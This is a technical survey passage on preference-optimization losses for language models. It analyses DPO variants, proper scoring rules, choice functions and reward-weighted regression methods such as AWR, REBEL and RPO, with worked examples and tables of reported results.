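$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\zeta(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)$$

The target becomes proportional to $\zeta e^{r/\beta}$, so each prior $\zeta$ defines a different optimal policy. Suitable priors recover eight methods, including DPO, SimPO and R-DPO, a variant designed to prevent overly long responses.

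R-DPO is the clearest case. It adds $c|y_w| - c|y_l|$ to DPO's scaled margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a positive constant. Take the prior $\zeta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{-c|y|/\beta}$. Then, up to a constant for the prompt,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\zeta(y)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c|y|$$

Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score cancels the constant and gives exactly R-DPO's margin. In the example pair, the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 30. With $c = 0.01$, the scaled margin rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.474, so training pushes the model less strongly toward a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one.

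R-DPO's optimal policy is the one RLHF would reach if each token reduced the reward by $c$. Suppose two responses have the same reward before this penalty, but one is 20 tokens longer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, the penalty multiplies the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

SimPO's prior is much stranger:

$$\zeta(y) \propto \pi(y|x)^{1-1/|y|}\,e^{\pm\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

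The sign is positive for a chosen response and negative for a rejected one. Substituting it produces SimPO's loss, but the prior now contains the policy being trained and the label it is supposed to predict. Tutunov and colleagues must assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another. Their derivation also holds $\zeta$ fixed while finding the best policy, which is impossible if $\zeta$ changes with the policy. Even without the target margin, solving the objective with this changing prior gives a score of $\beta(\log\pi(y|x)+1)/|y|$, which differs slightly from SimPO's.

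Such a prior exists for any logistic pairwise loss, because setting $\zeta = \pi e^{-S/\beta}$ recovers whatever score $S(y)$ the method uses. The framework is informative when the prior is fixed before training, as it is for DPO, R-DPO and DICE (which uses the policy from the previous training round). For the other five methods, the prior contains the current policy, so the recovery mostly restates the loss in new notation. The main exclusions are other loss shapes, such as IPO's, and methods with added terms, such as ORPO. Tutunov and colleagues could cover ORPO with extra constraints but consider this unprincipled.

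The link to mutual information, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the response, is also looser than the title suggests. Mutual information appears if $\zeta$ cannot depend on the prompt and is chosen to minimize the average KL penalty. The best prior is then the policy's response distribution averaged over prompts. None of the eight recoveries uses that prior, and even DPO's prior depends on the prompt.

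Tutunov and colleagues propose learning $\zeta$ together with the policy, because the extra freedom can only lower the minimum loss. But the loss can fall without the policy improving. If the policy stays equal to the reference policy and training only shrinks $\zeta(y_w)$ by a factor of $e^{50}$, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.007. They restrict the allowed priors, but a useful restriction would have to rule out this case. The paper contains no experiments.

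## Which losses a theory of human choice permits

If a designer can choose the prior freely, almost any loss fits, so a framework also needs grounds for ruling losses out. *DPO Unchained*, by Zhou and colleagues, takes these grounds from two older theories, Leonard Savage's theory of losses that encourage honest probabilities and a mathematical theory of human choice meant to be broader than the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting family includes nearly every training loss that falls as the margin grows, but it places tighter limits on what can replace the KL penalty.

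### Proper losses

Suppose judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time, and a model assigns probability $q$ to $y_1$ winning. The squared loss is $(1-q)^2$ when $y_1$ wins and $q^2$ when it loses. In the same two cases, the log loss is $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, and the absolute error is $1-q$ and $q$. The table gives the expected loss for three values of $q$.

| Loss | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.75$ | $q = 1$ |
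|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Log | 0.693 | 0.562 | infinite |
| Absolute error | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

The expected squared and log losses are lowest at the true probability, 0.75. The expected absolute error is lowest at 1, so a model trained on it would learn to make overconfident predictions. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest at the true probability, whatever that probability is, and strictly proper if no other prediction gives an equally low expected loss.

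Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, set out two facts about proper losses that matter here. First, the extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is always a Bregman divergence. For the squared loss it is $(p-q)^2$, and for the log loss it is the KL divergence. Second, the two halves of a proper loss determine each other. If $\ell_1(q)$ is the loss when $y_1$ wins and $\ell_0(q)$ the loss when it does not, a differentiable loss is proper exactly when

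$$\frac{-\ell_1'(q)}{1-q} = \frac{\ell_0'(q)}{q} \ge 0$$

Anyone who chooses one half has therefore chosen the other, up to a constant.

### Three ingredients

The first ingredient is a proper loss over all possible responses to a prompt. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss when response $y_i$ occurs and the model had reported the distribution $\pi$. The Bregman divergence of this loss replaces RLHF's KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues justify this by imagining repeated rounds of training: the policy from one round is the reference for the next, so the penalty should be lowest when the policy has not moved. The same steps as in DPO's derivation then give the score

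$$S(y_i) = \ell_i(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \ell_i(\pi)$$

up to a constant that cancels within a pair. With the log loss this is the log-ratio.

The second ingredient is a choice function $F$, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people choose one response over the other. It must be strictly increasing and satisfy $F(z) + F(-z) \le 1$. Under Bradley–Terry, $F = \sigma$ and the sum is exactly 1. If the sum is less than 1, the remainder is the probability that people decline to choose, as they might between two keynote speakers from unrelated fields.

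The third ingredient is another proper loss, defined over the two outcomes of a comparison, which scores the predicted choice. This loss can also determine the choice function, which is found by solving $v = \ell_0(q) - \ell_1(q)$ for $q$. The log loss gives $v = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so $q = \sigma(v)$. The squared loss gives $v = 2q - 1$, so $q = (1+v)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1.

| Method | Loss behind the penalty | Choice function | Training loss |
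|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log | $\sigma(v)$ | Log |
| IPO, clipped | Log | $(1+v)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1 | Squared |
| ORPO | Log, with a yes-or-no question for each response | $\sigma(v)$ | Log |

Zhou and colleagues derive the existence of $F$ from axioms about choice, which also cover lotteries that deliver one of two responses at random. One axiom, monotonicity, says that preferences must add up consistently. If A beats B at least as often as D beats B, and all three are then compared with C, A must beat C at least as often as D does. (The full axiom covers six options.)

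Applied to lotteries, this axiom is stricter than intended. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong response have Bradley–Terry strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and a coin toss chooses between the weak and the strong one. Against the weak response, the middling one wins 67% of the time and the coin toss 65%. Against the strong response, the order reverses, with the middling one winning 33% and the coin toss 35%, which breaks the axiom. The axiom has to hold for only one bias of the coin, but it fails for every bias if the responses vary finely enough in strength. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore violate the axioms of the theory that is meant to generalize it. This doesn't affect the results about losses, because they use only the function $F$.

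### Any increasing loss with any choice function

The training loss can be written as a function of the negated margin, $\psi(-v) = f(v)$. The main theorem is that, for any strictly increasing choice function, every strictly increasing $\psi$ is one half of some strictly proper loss. The proof is that $\psi$ is still increasing when expressed in terms of the predicted probability, and the equation above then gives the other half.

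For example, we can combine the exponential loss with the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is $e^{-v}$ when the first response wins, and the equation gives $v$, up to a constant, when the second wins. If the first response wins 75% of the time, the expected loss is $0.75e^{-v} + 0.25v$. Its minimum is at $v = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, the correct Bradley–Terry difference.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the choice model "vanishes" from the design of the algorithm. A designer can pick the penalty and the training loss without having to justify Bradley–Terry or any other choice model.

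This conclusion does not account for how training uses the data. A preference dataset always lists the chosen response first, so the exponential loss applies whichever response wins. When the second response wins, the loss is $e^{v}$ instead of $v$, so training never uses the second half of the proper loss, which guaranteed the right answer. The expected loss becomes $0.75e^{-v} + 0.25e^{v}$, which is minimized at $v = 0.55$, half the correct difference.

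Reid and Williamson had already proved the general result. When a differentiable loss depends only on the margin, the only choice function that makes it proper is

$$F(v) = \frac{f'(-v)}{f'(-v) + f'(v)}$$

apart from some freedom where the loss is flat. For the logistic loss this is $\sigma(v)$, and for the exponential loss it is $\sigma(2v)$. In ordinary training, then, the choice of $f$ is also a choice of model for the judges.

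A wrong model of the judges can also lead to a worse policy. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats $F$ as unknown and estimates it from the data along with the policy. In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 preference pairs, he generated the judgments from

$$F(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big)$$

With $s = 0$, the choice function is logistic. With $s = 1.5$, it is nearly flat around zero, so at $u = 0.5$ judges pick the better response only 51% of the time, compared with 88% in the logistic case. Kallus compared the policies' average reward at a fixed KL from the reference. All methods did well at $s = 0$, but DPO got worse as $s$ grew. OSPO, the best method throughout, re-estimates the choice function as the policy changes.

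Kallus saw the same pattern when he trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on judgments simulated from a reward model's scores. There, the methods that estimate $F$ were noisier. The most stable alternative to DPO kept the logistic loss but compared pairs with other pairs. Kallus treats this experiment as qualitative because it had only four repetitions. Still, both experiments contradict the idea that designers can ignore the choice model.

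### Convexity is optional, monotonicity is not

The theorem requires $f$ to decrease everywhere, but $f$ need not be convex. When Zhou and colleagues presented the paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they added to its title that convexity is dispensable.

If the choice function comes from the training loss in the way described above, the resulting loss is always convex. Other combinations can give non-convex losses, such as the Savage loss, which combines the squared loss with the logistic choice function. This loss is proper under Bradley–Terry by Reid and Williamson's formula. They had also worked out in 2009 which combinations are convex, so non-convex proper losses were already known, but the argument for using them in preference optimization is new.

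The freedom to drop convexity does not extend to the penalty, because a Bregman divergence needs a convex generator. Pipano and colleagues did drop convexity in the penalty, but for f-divergences, which are a different family.

Properness does not protect against wrong labels either. Minimizing a strictly proper loss fits the model to the label frequencies in the data, including flipped labels. Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to such noise and point out that a non-convex one can fail in the same way. Any benefit of non-convexity has to come from how training proceeds, such as the small weight that the Savage loss gives to badly misjudged pairs.

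The requirement that the loss keep falling rules out IPO, whose squared loss $(v-1)^2$ rises again beyond $v = 1$. The same requirement would rule out DiscoPOP, a loss found by automatic search, which rises over a short stretch near zero. For IPO, Reid and Williamson's formula gives the choice function $(1+v)/2$, which is a valid probability between $v = -1$ and $v = 1$ but exceeds 1 for larger margins.

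The clipped version avoids this. At one scale setting, the squared loss with its own choice function gives

$$f(v) = \begin{cases} -v & v < -1 \\ (1-v)^2/4 & -1 \le v \le 1 \\ 0 & v > 1 \end{cases}$$

In the middle range, the clipped loss is a quarter of GPO's squared loss. Training with it leads to the same reward difference, $2p-1$, but a pair that has passed the target gets no further update, whereas the squared loss would pull it back. Because the clipped loss has a flat part, it is not strictly decreasing, so the main theorem doesn't cover it. Zhou and colleagues include it through the narrower construction, where the choice function comes from the training loss.

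Experiments so far show no large difference that matches the boundary between the two versions. Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss gave similar results to the truncated quadratic, which is flat beyond the target.

### Why the logarithm is hard to replace

Many losses are proper for two outcomes, but most of them stop being proper for three or more if the loss for each response depends only on the probability reported for that response. Suppose three responses have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loss is $(1-q_i)^2$ when response $i$ occurs, where $q_i$ is its reported probability. The expected loss is lowest for a report of about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03 rather than the true probabilities, so the squared loss is no longer proper.

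The reason is a matter of counting. At an honest report, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the expected loss unchanged. This requires $p_i\,\ell_i'(p_i)$ to have the same value for every response. With at least three responses, one probability can vary while another stays fixed, so the product must be a constant, $-K$. Then $\ell_i'(p) = -K/p$, and the loss is

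$$\ell_i(p) = -K\log p + \text{constant}$$

With two responses the argument fails, because neither probability can change without the other.

Versions of this result go back to the 1950s. Zhou and colleagues claim to strengthen it by requiring the loss to be proper for only one target distribution. That condition is too weak, because the loss $(q_i - t_i)^2$ is lowest at its fixed target $t$ but is not logarithmic. Their proof uses properness at every distribution, and the result holds under that condition.

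A language model has far more than three possible responses, so the theorem applies to it. A designer who replaces the logarithm in DPO's score with another function of the response's probability therefore cannot assume that the new score comes from a proper loss. Zhou and colleagues give AlphaPO, which replaces the logarithm with a power, as a variant whose score may not come from one.

The framework also excludes f-DPO and χPO, which score a response by a function of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A Bregman penalty instead gives the difference between a function's values at $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logarithm fits both descriptions because the log of a ratio is a difference of logs. The exclusion comes from Savage's further assumption that the loss is an average over outcomes. The argument from repeated rounds of training alone would not exclude the other f-divergences, since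 they too are lowest when the policy has not moved.

The repair is to ask a yes-or-no question about every response: did this one occur or not? Each answer gets a two-outcome proper loss, and the losses add up. With the log loss, the total when $y_i$ occurs is

$$\ell_i(q) = -\log q_i - \sum_{j\ne i}\log(1-q_j)$$

This is proper for any number of responses. The sum runs over nearly all possible responses, but almost all of it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Each response is left with its log-odds, $\log q_i - \log(1-q_i)$, which is ORPO's score. ORPO has no reference model, but a reference that gives every response the same probability would also cancel. ORPO's supervised term still does not come from the theory.

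The same repair works for the squared loss and gives a score of $2(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This score would be useless for whole responses, because a response with log-probability −40 has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$ and its score would hardly change during training. At that probability, the log-odds and the log-probability are practically identical, so ORPO differs noticeably from a logarithmic score only because it uses average per-token probabilities, which are 0.45 and 0.27 in the example pair. These averages do not sum to 1 over all responses, so the theorem does not strictly apply to ORPO as people use it.

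### Target margins and length

Adding a constant to one half of a proper loss keeps the loss proper, since the constant doesn't depend on the reported probability, but it shifts the choice function that the loss gives. For the log loss, the result is SimPO's loss with a target margin, $-\log\sigma(v-\gamma)$, and the choice function is $F(v) = \sigma(v-\gamma)$.

A positive target margin therefore seems to model people who sometimes abstain. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and two equally good responses, people would pick each one 38% of the time and neither 24% of the time. Zhou and colleagues accept every $\gamma \ge 0$ for this reason. However, one of their axioms requires that people never abstain when comparing an option with itself, so $F(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A shifted logistic function satisfies this only if $\gamma = 0$.

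SimPO's training data also contain no abstentions, so the target margin only exaggerates preferences. When 75% of judges prefer one response, the learned reward difference is 1.40 with a margin of $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1.10 without the margin.

For length normalization, Zhou and colleagues look for one probability that best summarizes the probabilities of a response's tokens. They choose the number with the smallest total Bregman divergence to all of them. The KL divergence leads to the geometric mean, whose logarithm is

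$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x)$$

This is SimPO's score. A different generator, $-\log p$, gives the Itakura–Saito divergence and leads to the harmonic mean. If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.30 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

The paper equates the harmonic mean with R-DPO's correction by writing the mean's logarithm as $\log\pi(y|x) + \alpha|y|$. But R-DPO's coefficient on length is a fixed number, while $\alpha$ here takes whatever value makes the equation true, which is 0.35 for the two tokens above and 0.05 if both have probability 0.9. Any score can be written this way. The derivation of SimPO's score is more informative because it shows why averaging logarithms is a natural summary. But these summaries, like ORPO's averages, are not a probability distribution over responses, so the step from penalty to score no longer follows from the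 objective.

### The toy experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment. It equals the exponential loss $e^{-v}$ for $v \ge \log(2/a)$ and $a - \frac{a^2}{4}e^{v}$ below that point, so the gradient weight shrinks on badly misjudged pairs. By comparison, the exponential loss gives a pair at $v = -3$ a weight of 20.1.

| $a$ | Bends below $v =$ | Largest weight | Weight at $v=-3$ | Win rate against exponential |
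|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 44.6% |
| 6 | −1.10 | 3 | 0.45 | 54.5% |
| 10 | −1.61 | 5 | 1.24 | 53.0% |

They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on the UltraFeedback dataset for 200 steps of 8 pairs each. A Gemini model compared the responses on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates are averages over two runs. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a single run has a standard error of about 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs.

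The new loss and the exponential one are identical at the start of training, when every margin is zero. They differ only on pairs that the policy later ranks clearly wrong. With 1,600 training pairs, few margins may ever fall below −1.61, so much of the 3-point lead at $a = 10$ could be chance. Gradient clipping also limited the damage that large exponential weights could do. The baseline was the exponential loss, not DPO's logistic loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether a non-convex loss improves on standard practice.

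The comparison also doesn't test the theory, because both losses are admissible, with the same penalty, and the framework doesn't predict which should perform better. The framework also admits losses that nobody should use. For example, $f(v) = -v$ decreases everywhere and also satisfies GPO's condition on the slope at zero. If 51% of judges prefer a response, the expected loss is $-0.02v$, which has no minimum, so training pushes the margin up forever.

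Properness concerns predicted choices, and a policy can predict choices better without writing better text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that a policy can lower DPO's loss while still preferring the rejected response. The example pair from the first section is such a case.

Criteria that apply to the trained policy itself can be more informative about performance. For instance, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examines whether a method moves smoothly from the reference model to the preferences in the data as its settings change. It finds that existing DPO methods do not meet this criterion and proposes a loss designed to do better. DPO's log loss is strictly proper, so a loss can meet Savage's standard and still fail this one.

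## Regression weighted by rewards or advantages

Most of the losses so far use only a label for which of two responses is better. When a reward model or a program can score each response, converting the scores into preferences discards how much better one response is. Two families of supervised losses keep the scores, one as weights on an ordinary imitation loss and the other as targets for the policy's implicit reward.

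The weighting idea comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) trained simulated robot arms to follow a path with little effort. The controller tried slightly random motor commands and was then refitted to them, with more weight on those with lower penalties. A command with penalty $c$ got a weight proportional to $e^{-\tau c}$, and $\tau$ rose as penalties fell, which made the weights more sensitive to differences in penalty. In a small example, adapting $\tau$ this way made learning four times as fast. After about two hours of training, the commands for an arm with three joints were almost identical to the optimal ones.

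### From the optimal policy to a weighted loss

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived a similar loss from a KL-constrained objective. For a language model, the whole response counts as one action. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the stored responses and $V(x)$ its average reward on prompt $x$. The advantage is then $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$. The policy that maximizes the expected advantage while staying close to $\mu$ has the same form as RLHF's optimum:

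$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y|x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

To fit the trainable policy to this target, Peng and colleagues minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. The only part that depends on the policy is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi]$, and an average over $\pi^*$ is a weighted average over $\mu$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big] = -\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

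Dropping the factor $1/Z(x)$ leaves the loss of advantage-weighted regression (AWR):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

This is supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response.

Within one prompt, neither $Z(x)$ nor $V(x)$ changes the optimum, because each multiplies all the weights by the same factor. They matter when one network is trained on many prompts, because they change how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. Suppose every response to an easy prompt scores 2 points higher than every response to a hard one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and raw rewards in the exponent, the easy prompt gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times as much weight. Subtracting $V(x)$ from the rewards removes this imbalance.

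In Peng and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, removing $V$ hurt performance. On a four-legged robot, AWR reached a total reward of 5,067 and reward-weighted regression only 181, though AWR also reused older data. When trained on a fixed dataset, as in offline alignment, AWR matched or beat the policies that had generated the data.

### Three responses to one prompt

If the data contain three equally common responses with advantages 1, 0 and −1, the optimal policy gives each one a probability equal to its normalized weight.

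| $\beta$ | $A = 1$ | $A = 0$ | $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |

As $\beta$ grows, the weights become equal and the method becomes plain supervised fine-tuning. As $\beta$ shrinks, it becomes fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response alone. The other two responses have no influence in that case, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake if the reward model has overrated the top response.

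Exponential weights can also destabilize training, so Peng and colleagues cap them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best response has a raw weight of about 22,000. A cap of 20, for example, reduces its share from 99.995% to 95%. The cap can also give good responses the same weight when their advantages differ. An advantage of 0.5 gives a raw weight of 148, so after capping it counts the same as an advantage of 1.

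If a prompt has only one stored response, its weight does not affect the optimum, because the loss $-w\log\pi(y|x)$ is lowest at $\pi(y|x) = 1$ for any positive $w$, even if the response is terrible. The weight matters only because all prompts share one network, so fitting one can worsen the fit to another, and because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

### Positive weights and DPO

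AWR and DPO have the same target policy for a given reward if the data come from the reference policy. Otherwise the targets differ, because DPO stays anchored to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through its log-ratios, while AWR is anchored to the distribution that produced the data. AWR's anchoring can be an advantage when a stronger model wrote the responses.

DPO and AWR update the model differently even when they share a target. DPO gives the rejected response a negative weight, while AWR weights each response by an exponential, which is always positive. AWR therefore imitates a bad response less than a good one and never directly lowers its probability. If only three responses are possible, the bad one still loses probability, because the three probabilities must sum to 1. But with a language model, the responses in the dataset hold almost none of the total probability, so a training step can raise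 all their probabilities at the expense of text outside the dataset.

Positive weights are useful when most of the data are good. They avoid the pressure in DPO that can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and a wrong score does limited harm because the model only imitates responses in the dataset. But they make poor use of the data when failures carry much of the information. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on LeetCode programming problems. The model's average pass rate was 20.9% before training, 18.8% after fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, and 30.2% after DPO, which also used the worse solutions.

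### Dropping below-average responses

Advantage-leftover-lunch RL (A-LoL), from Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, deals with bad responses by discarding every example with a negative advantage. It estimates $V(x)$ with a small added network, trained on the rewards of the reference model's own responses. The remaining examples get the update

$$A(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$$

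Baheti and colleagues make the weight proportional to the advantage instead of exponential in it, and they use no $\beta$. The probability ratio has the same role as in Nguyen and colleagues' reweighted DPO, and they clip it to keep training stable. They also sample examples in proportion to their advantage, so an example with an advantage of 2 counts about four times as much as one with an advantage of 1.

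They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the HH dialogues. A-LoL used only the preferred responses and dropped about a third of them. The average score from a separate reward model was 51.9 for ordinary supervised training, 54.8 for weighting by raw reward, and 58.6 for DPO. The table compares DPO with two versions of A-LoL, one of which applies the probability ratio to each token separately. The percentages are win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset.

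| Method | Reward score | Average length | Safer, GPT-4 | Safer, people | More helpful, GPT-4 | More helpful, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 60.2% | 53.5% | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 68.4% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL, per token | 57.6 | 40.1 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 49.3% |

A-LoL came close to DPO's score with much shorter responses. GPT-4 preferred A-LoL by a wide margin, but the human judgments are inconclusive because they cover fewer than 50 safety comparisons and 140 helpfulness comparisons per method, giving standard errors of about 7 and 4 percentage points.

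In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues trained chatbots on either upvoted or heavily downvoted Reddit replies. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, including fluency, safety and the predicted chance of upvotes. The per-token version of A-LoL reached 3.28 with upvoted replies and 3.18 with downvoted ones, from starting points of 2.93 and 2.87. A-LoL had discarded 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones. Filtering evidently recovered useful examples from poor data, but the experiment used the same five scores for training and testing, which favours any method that optimizes them.

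### Regression on reward differences

The second family of losses treats the reward as a target. For RLHF's optimal policy, the scaled margin between two responses equals the difference between their rewards. REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, minimizes the squared gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}} = \Big(v - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. IPO's squared loss is, up to scale, the special case in which every pair has a reward difference of ½.

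In the example pair from the first section, the scaled margin is 0.3. If the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected response's by 2, the gradient weight is $2(2 - 0.3) = 3.4$, again leaving out $\beta$. If it exceeds it by only 0.1, the weight is −0.4, and training shrinks the margin. DPO's weight is 0.43 in both cases.

REBEL runs in rounds, and the policy from one round generates new responses and becomes the reference for the next. If every regression is exact, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore produce the $\beta = 0.5$ row of the table of three responses. The policy moves further from the original model with each round.

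Gao and colleagues connect this to an older reinforcement learning method, the natural policy gradient, which limits each step by how much it changes the policy's output distribution instead of its parameters. Linearizing the log-ratios and solving the regression in one step recovers that method. They also prove a guarantee for inexact regression. After $T$ rounds, the best policy so far falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

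$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared regression error and $C$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of a response under $\pi^*$ and under the distribution used for the second response in each pair. The result turns reinforcement learning into a sequence of prediction problems, but for whole responses $C$ can be enormous.

The summarization experiments partly separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh data. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones.

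| Model size | DPO, stored pairs | DPO, fresh pairs | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

DPO with fresh pairs differs from REBEL only in its loss, which uses binary labels made from the same reward differences. REBEL's squared loss on the reward differences added 7 to 8 points. The rest of its lead over ordinary DPO came from training on fresh pairs.

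REBEL and DPO both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, each containing the best and worst of five responses. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (48.3% vs. 44.9%), but their raw win rates were nearly equal (41.8% vs. 41.6%). A second round raised REBEL's length-controlled win rate to 50.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.4.

### Reward-aware preference optimization

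Researchers at NVIDIA generalized the idea. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, define a loss (RPO) that compares the implicit reward difference with an explicit one under any chosen distance $\mathbb{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\Big[\,v\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r^\star$ is a reward model and $\eta$ sets the scale of its scores. One distance is half the squared difference between the scaled margin and the target. The other converts both to win probabilities with the logistic function and takes the KL divergence between them, which amounts to DPO with soft labels. Both distances are zero when the scaled margin equals the target, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta r^\star/\beta}$ and depends on $\eta$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio.

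For a target $d$, the gradient weight is $d - v$ under the squared distance and $\sigma(d) - \sigma(v)$ under the KL distance. A pair with $v = 0.3$ and $d = 3.3$ gets weights of 3 and 0.39, while a pair with $v = 3$ and $d = 6$ gets 3 and 0.045. The KL distance therefore gives little weight to errors on pairs that the policy already separates well. Doubling both $\eta$ and $\beta$ doubles $v$ and $d$, which changes which pairs training concentrates on without changing the optimum.

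Particular choices of distance and target recover existing methods:

| Method | Distance | Target difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | KL | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, where $c$ is the assumed share of correct labels |
| IPO | Squared | ½ |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | Difference from a reward model |
| SimPO without a target margin | KL | Infinite, with a different reference |
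| RLOO | Squared, extended to several responses | Difference from a reward model, on fresh responses |

The paper's list also includes DNO, BRAIn and SteerLM 2.0. In DNO, the reward is the probability that a response beats one from the current policy.

The SimPO entry does not work as stated. It replaces the reference model's log-probability with a multiple of the response's length, which subtracts a length term from the score, whereas SimPO divides the response's log-probability by its length. Matching SimPO also requires length normalization, as in Gorbatovski and colleagues' account.

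RLOO is a reinforcement learning method like GRPO, but it compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses. Sun and colleagues subtract the same kind of average from both the implicit and explicit rewards. The gradient of the squared distance between the resulting values then equals RLOO's gradient, including its KL penalty. With two responses, this loss is the same as REBEL's with a fixed reference.

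### What the RPO experiments separate

Public benchmark results depend both on the quality of an algorithm and on how well its training data matches the benchmark. Sun and colleagues avoided this confound by treating one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as ground truth, using it both to label the training data and to score the results. They fine-tuned Llama-3 base models, sampled responses to 120,000 real user prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on held-out prompts.

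| Loss | Responses per prompt | Data | Reward | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Stored | True judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | Stored | True judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 2 | Stored | True judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO, KL | 2 | Stored | True judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, KL | 4 | Stored | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared | 2 | Stored | True judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
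| RPO, squared | 4 | Stored | True judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, KL | 4 | Fresh | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, squared | 4 | Fresh | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, KL | 4 | Fresh | Learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RPO, squared | 4 | Fresh | Learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |

In offline training, knowing the size of the reward difference did not help. DPO, which used only the preference labels, did at least as well as RPO, even though RPO received reward scores that were correct by construction. Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend the KL version of RPO for offline training. Using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference.

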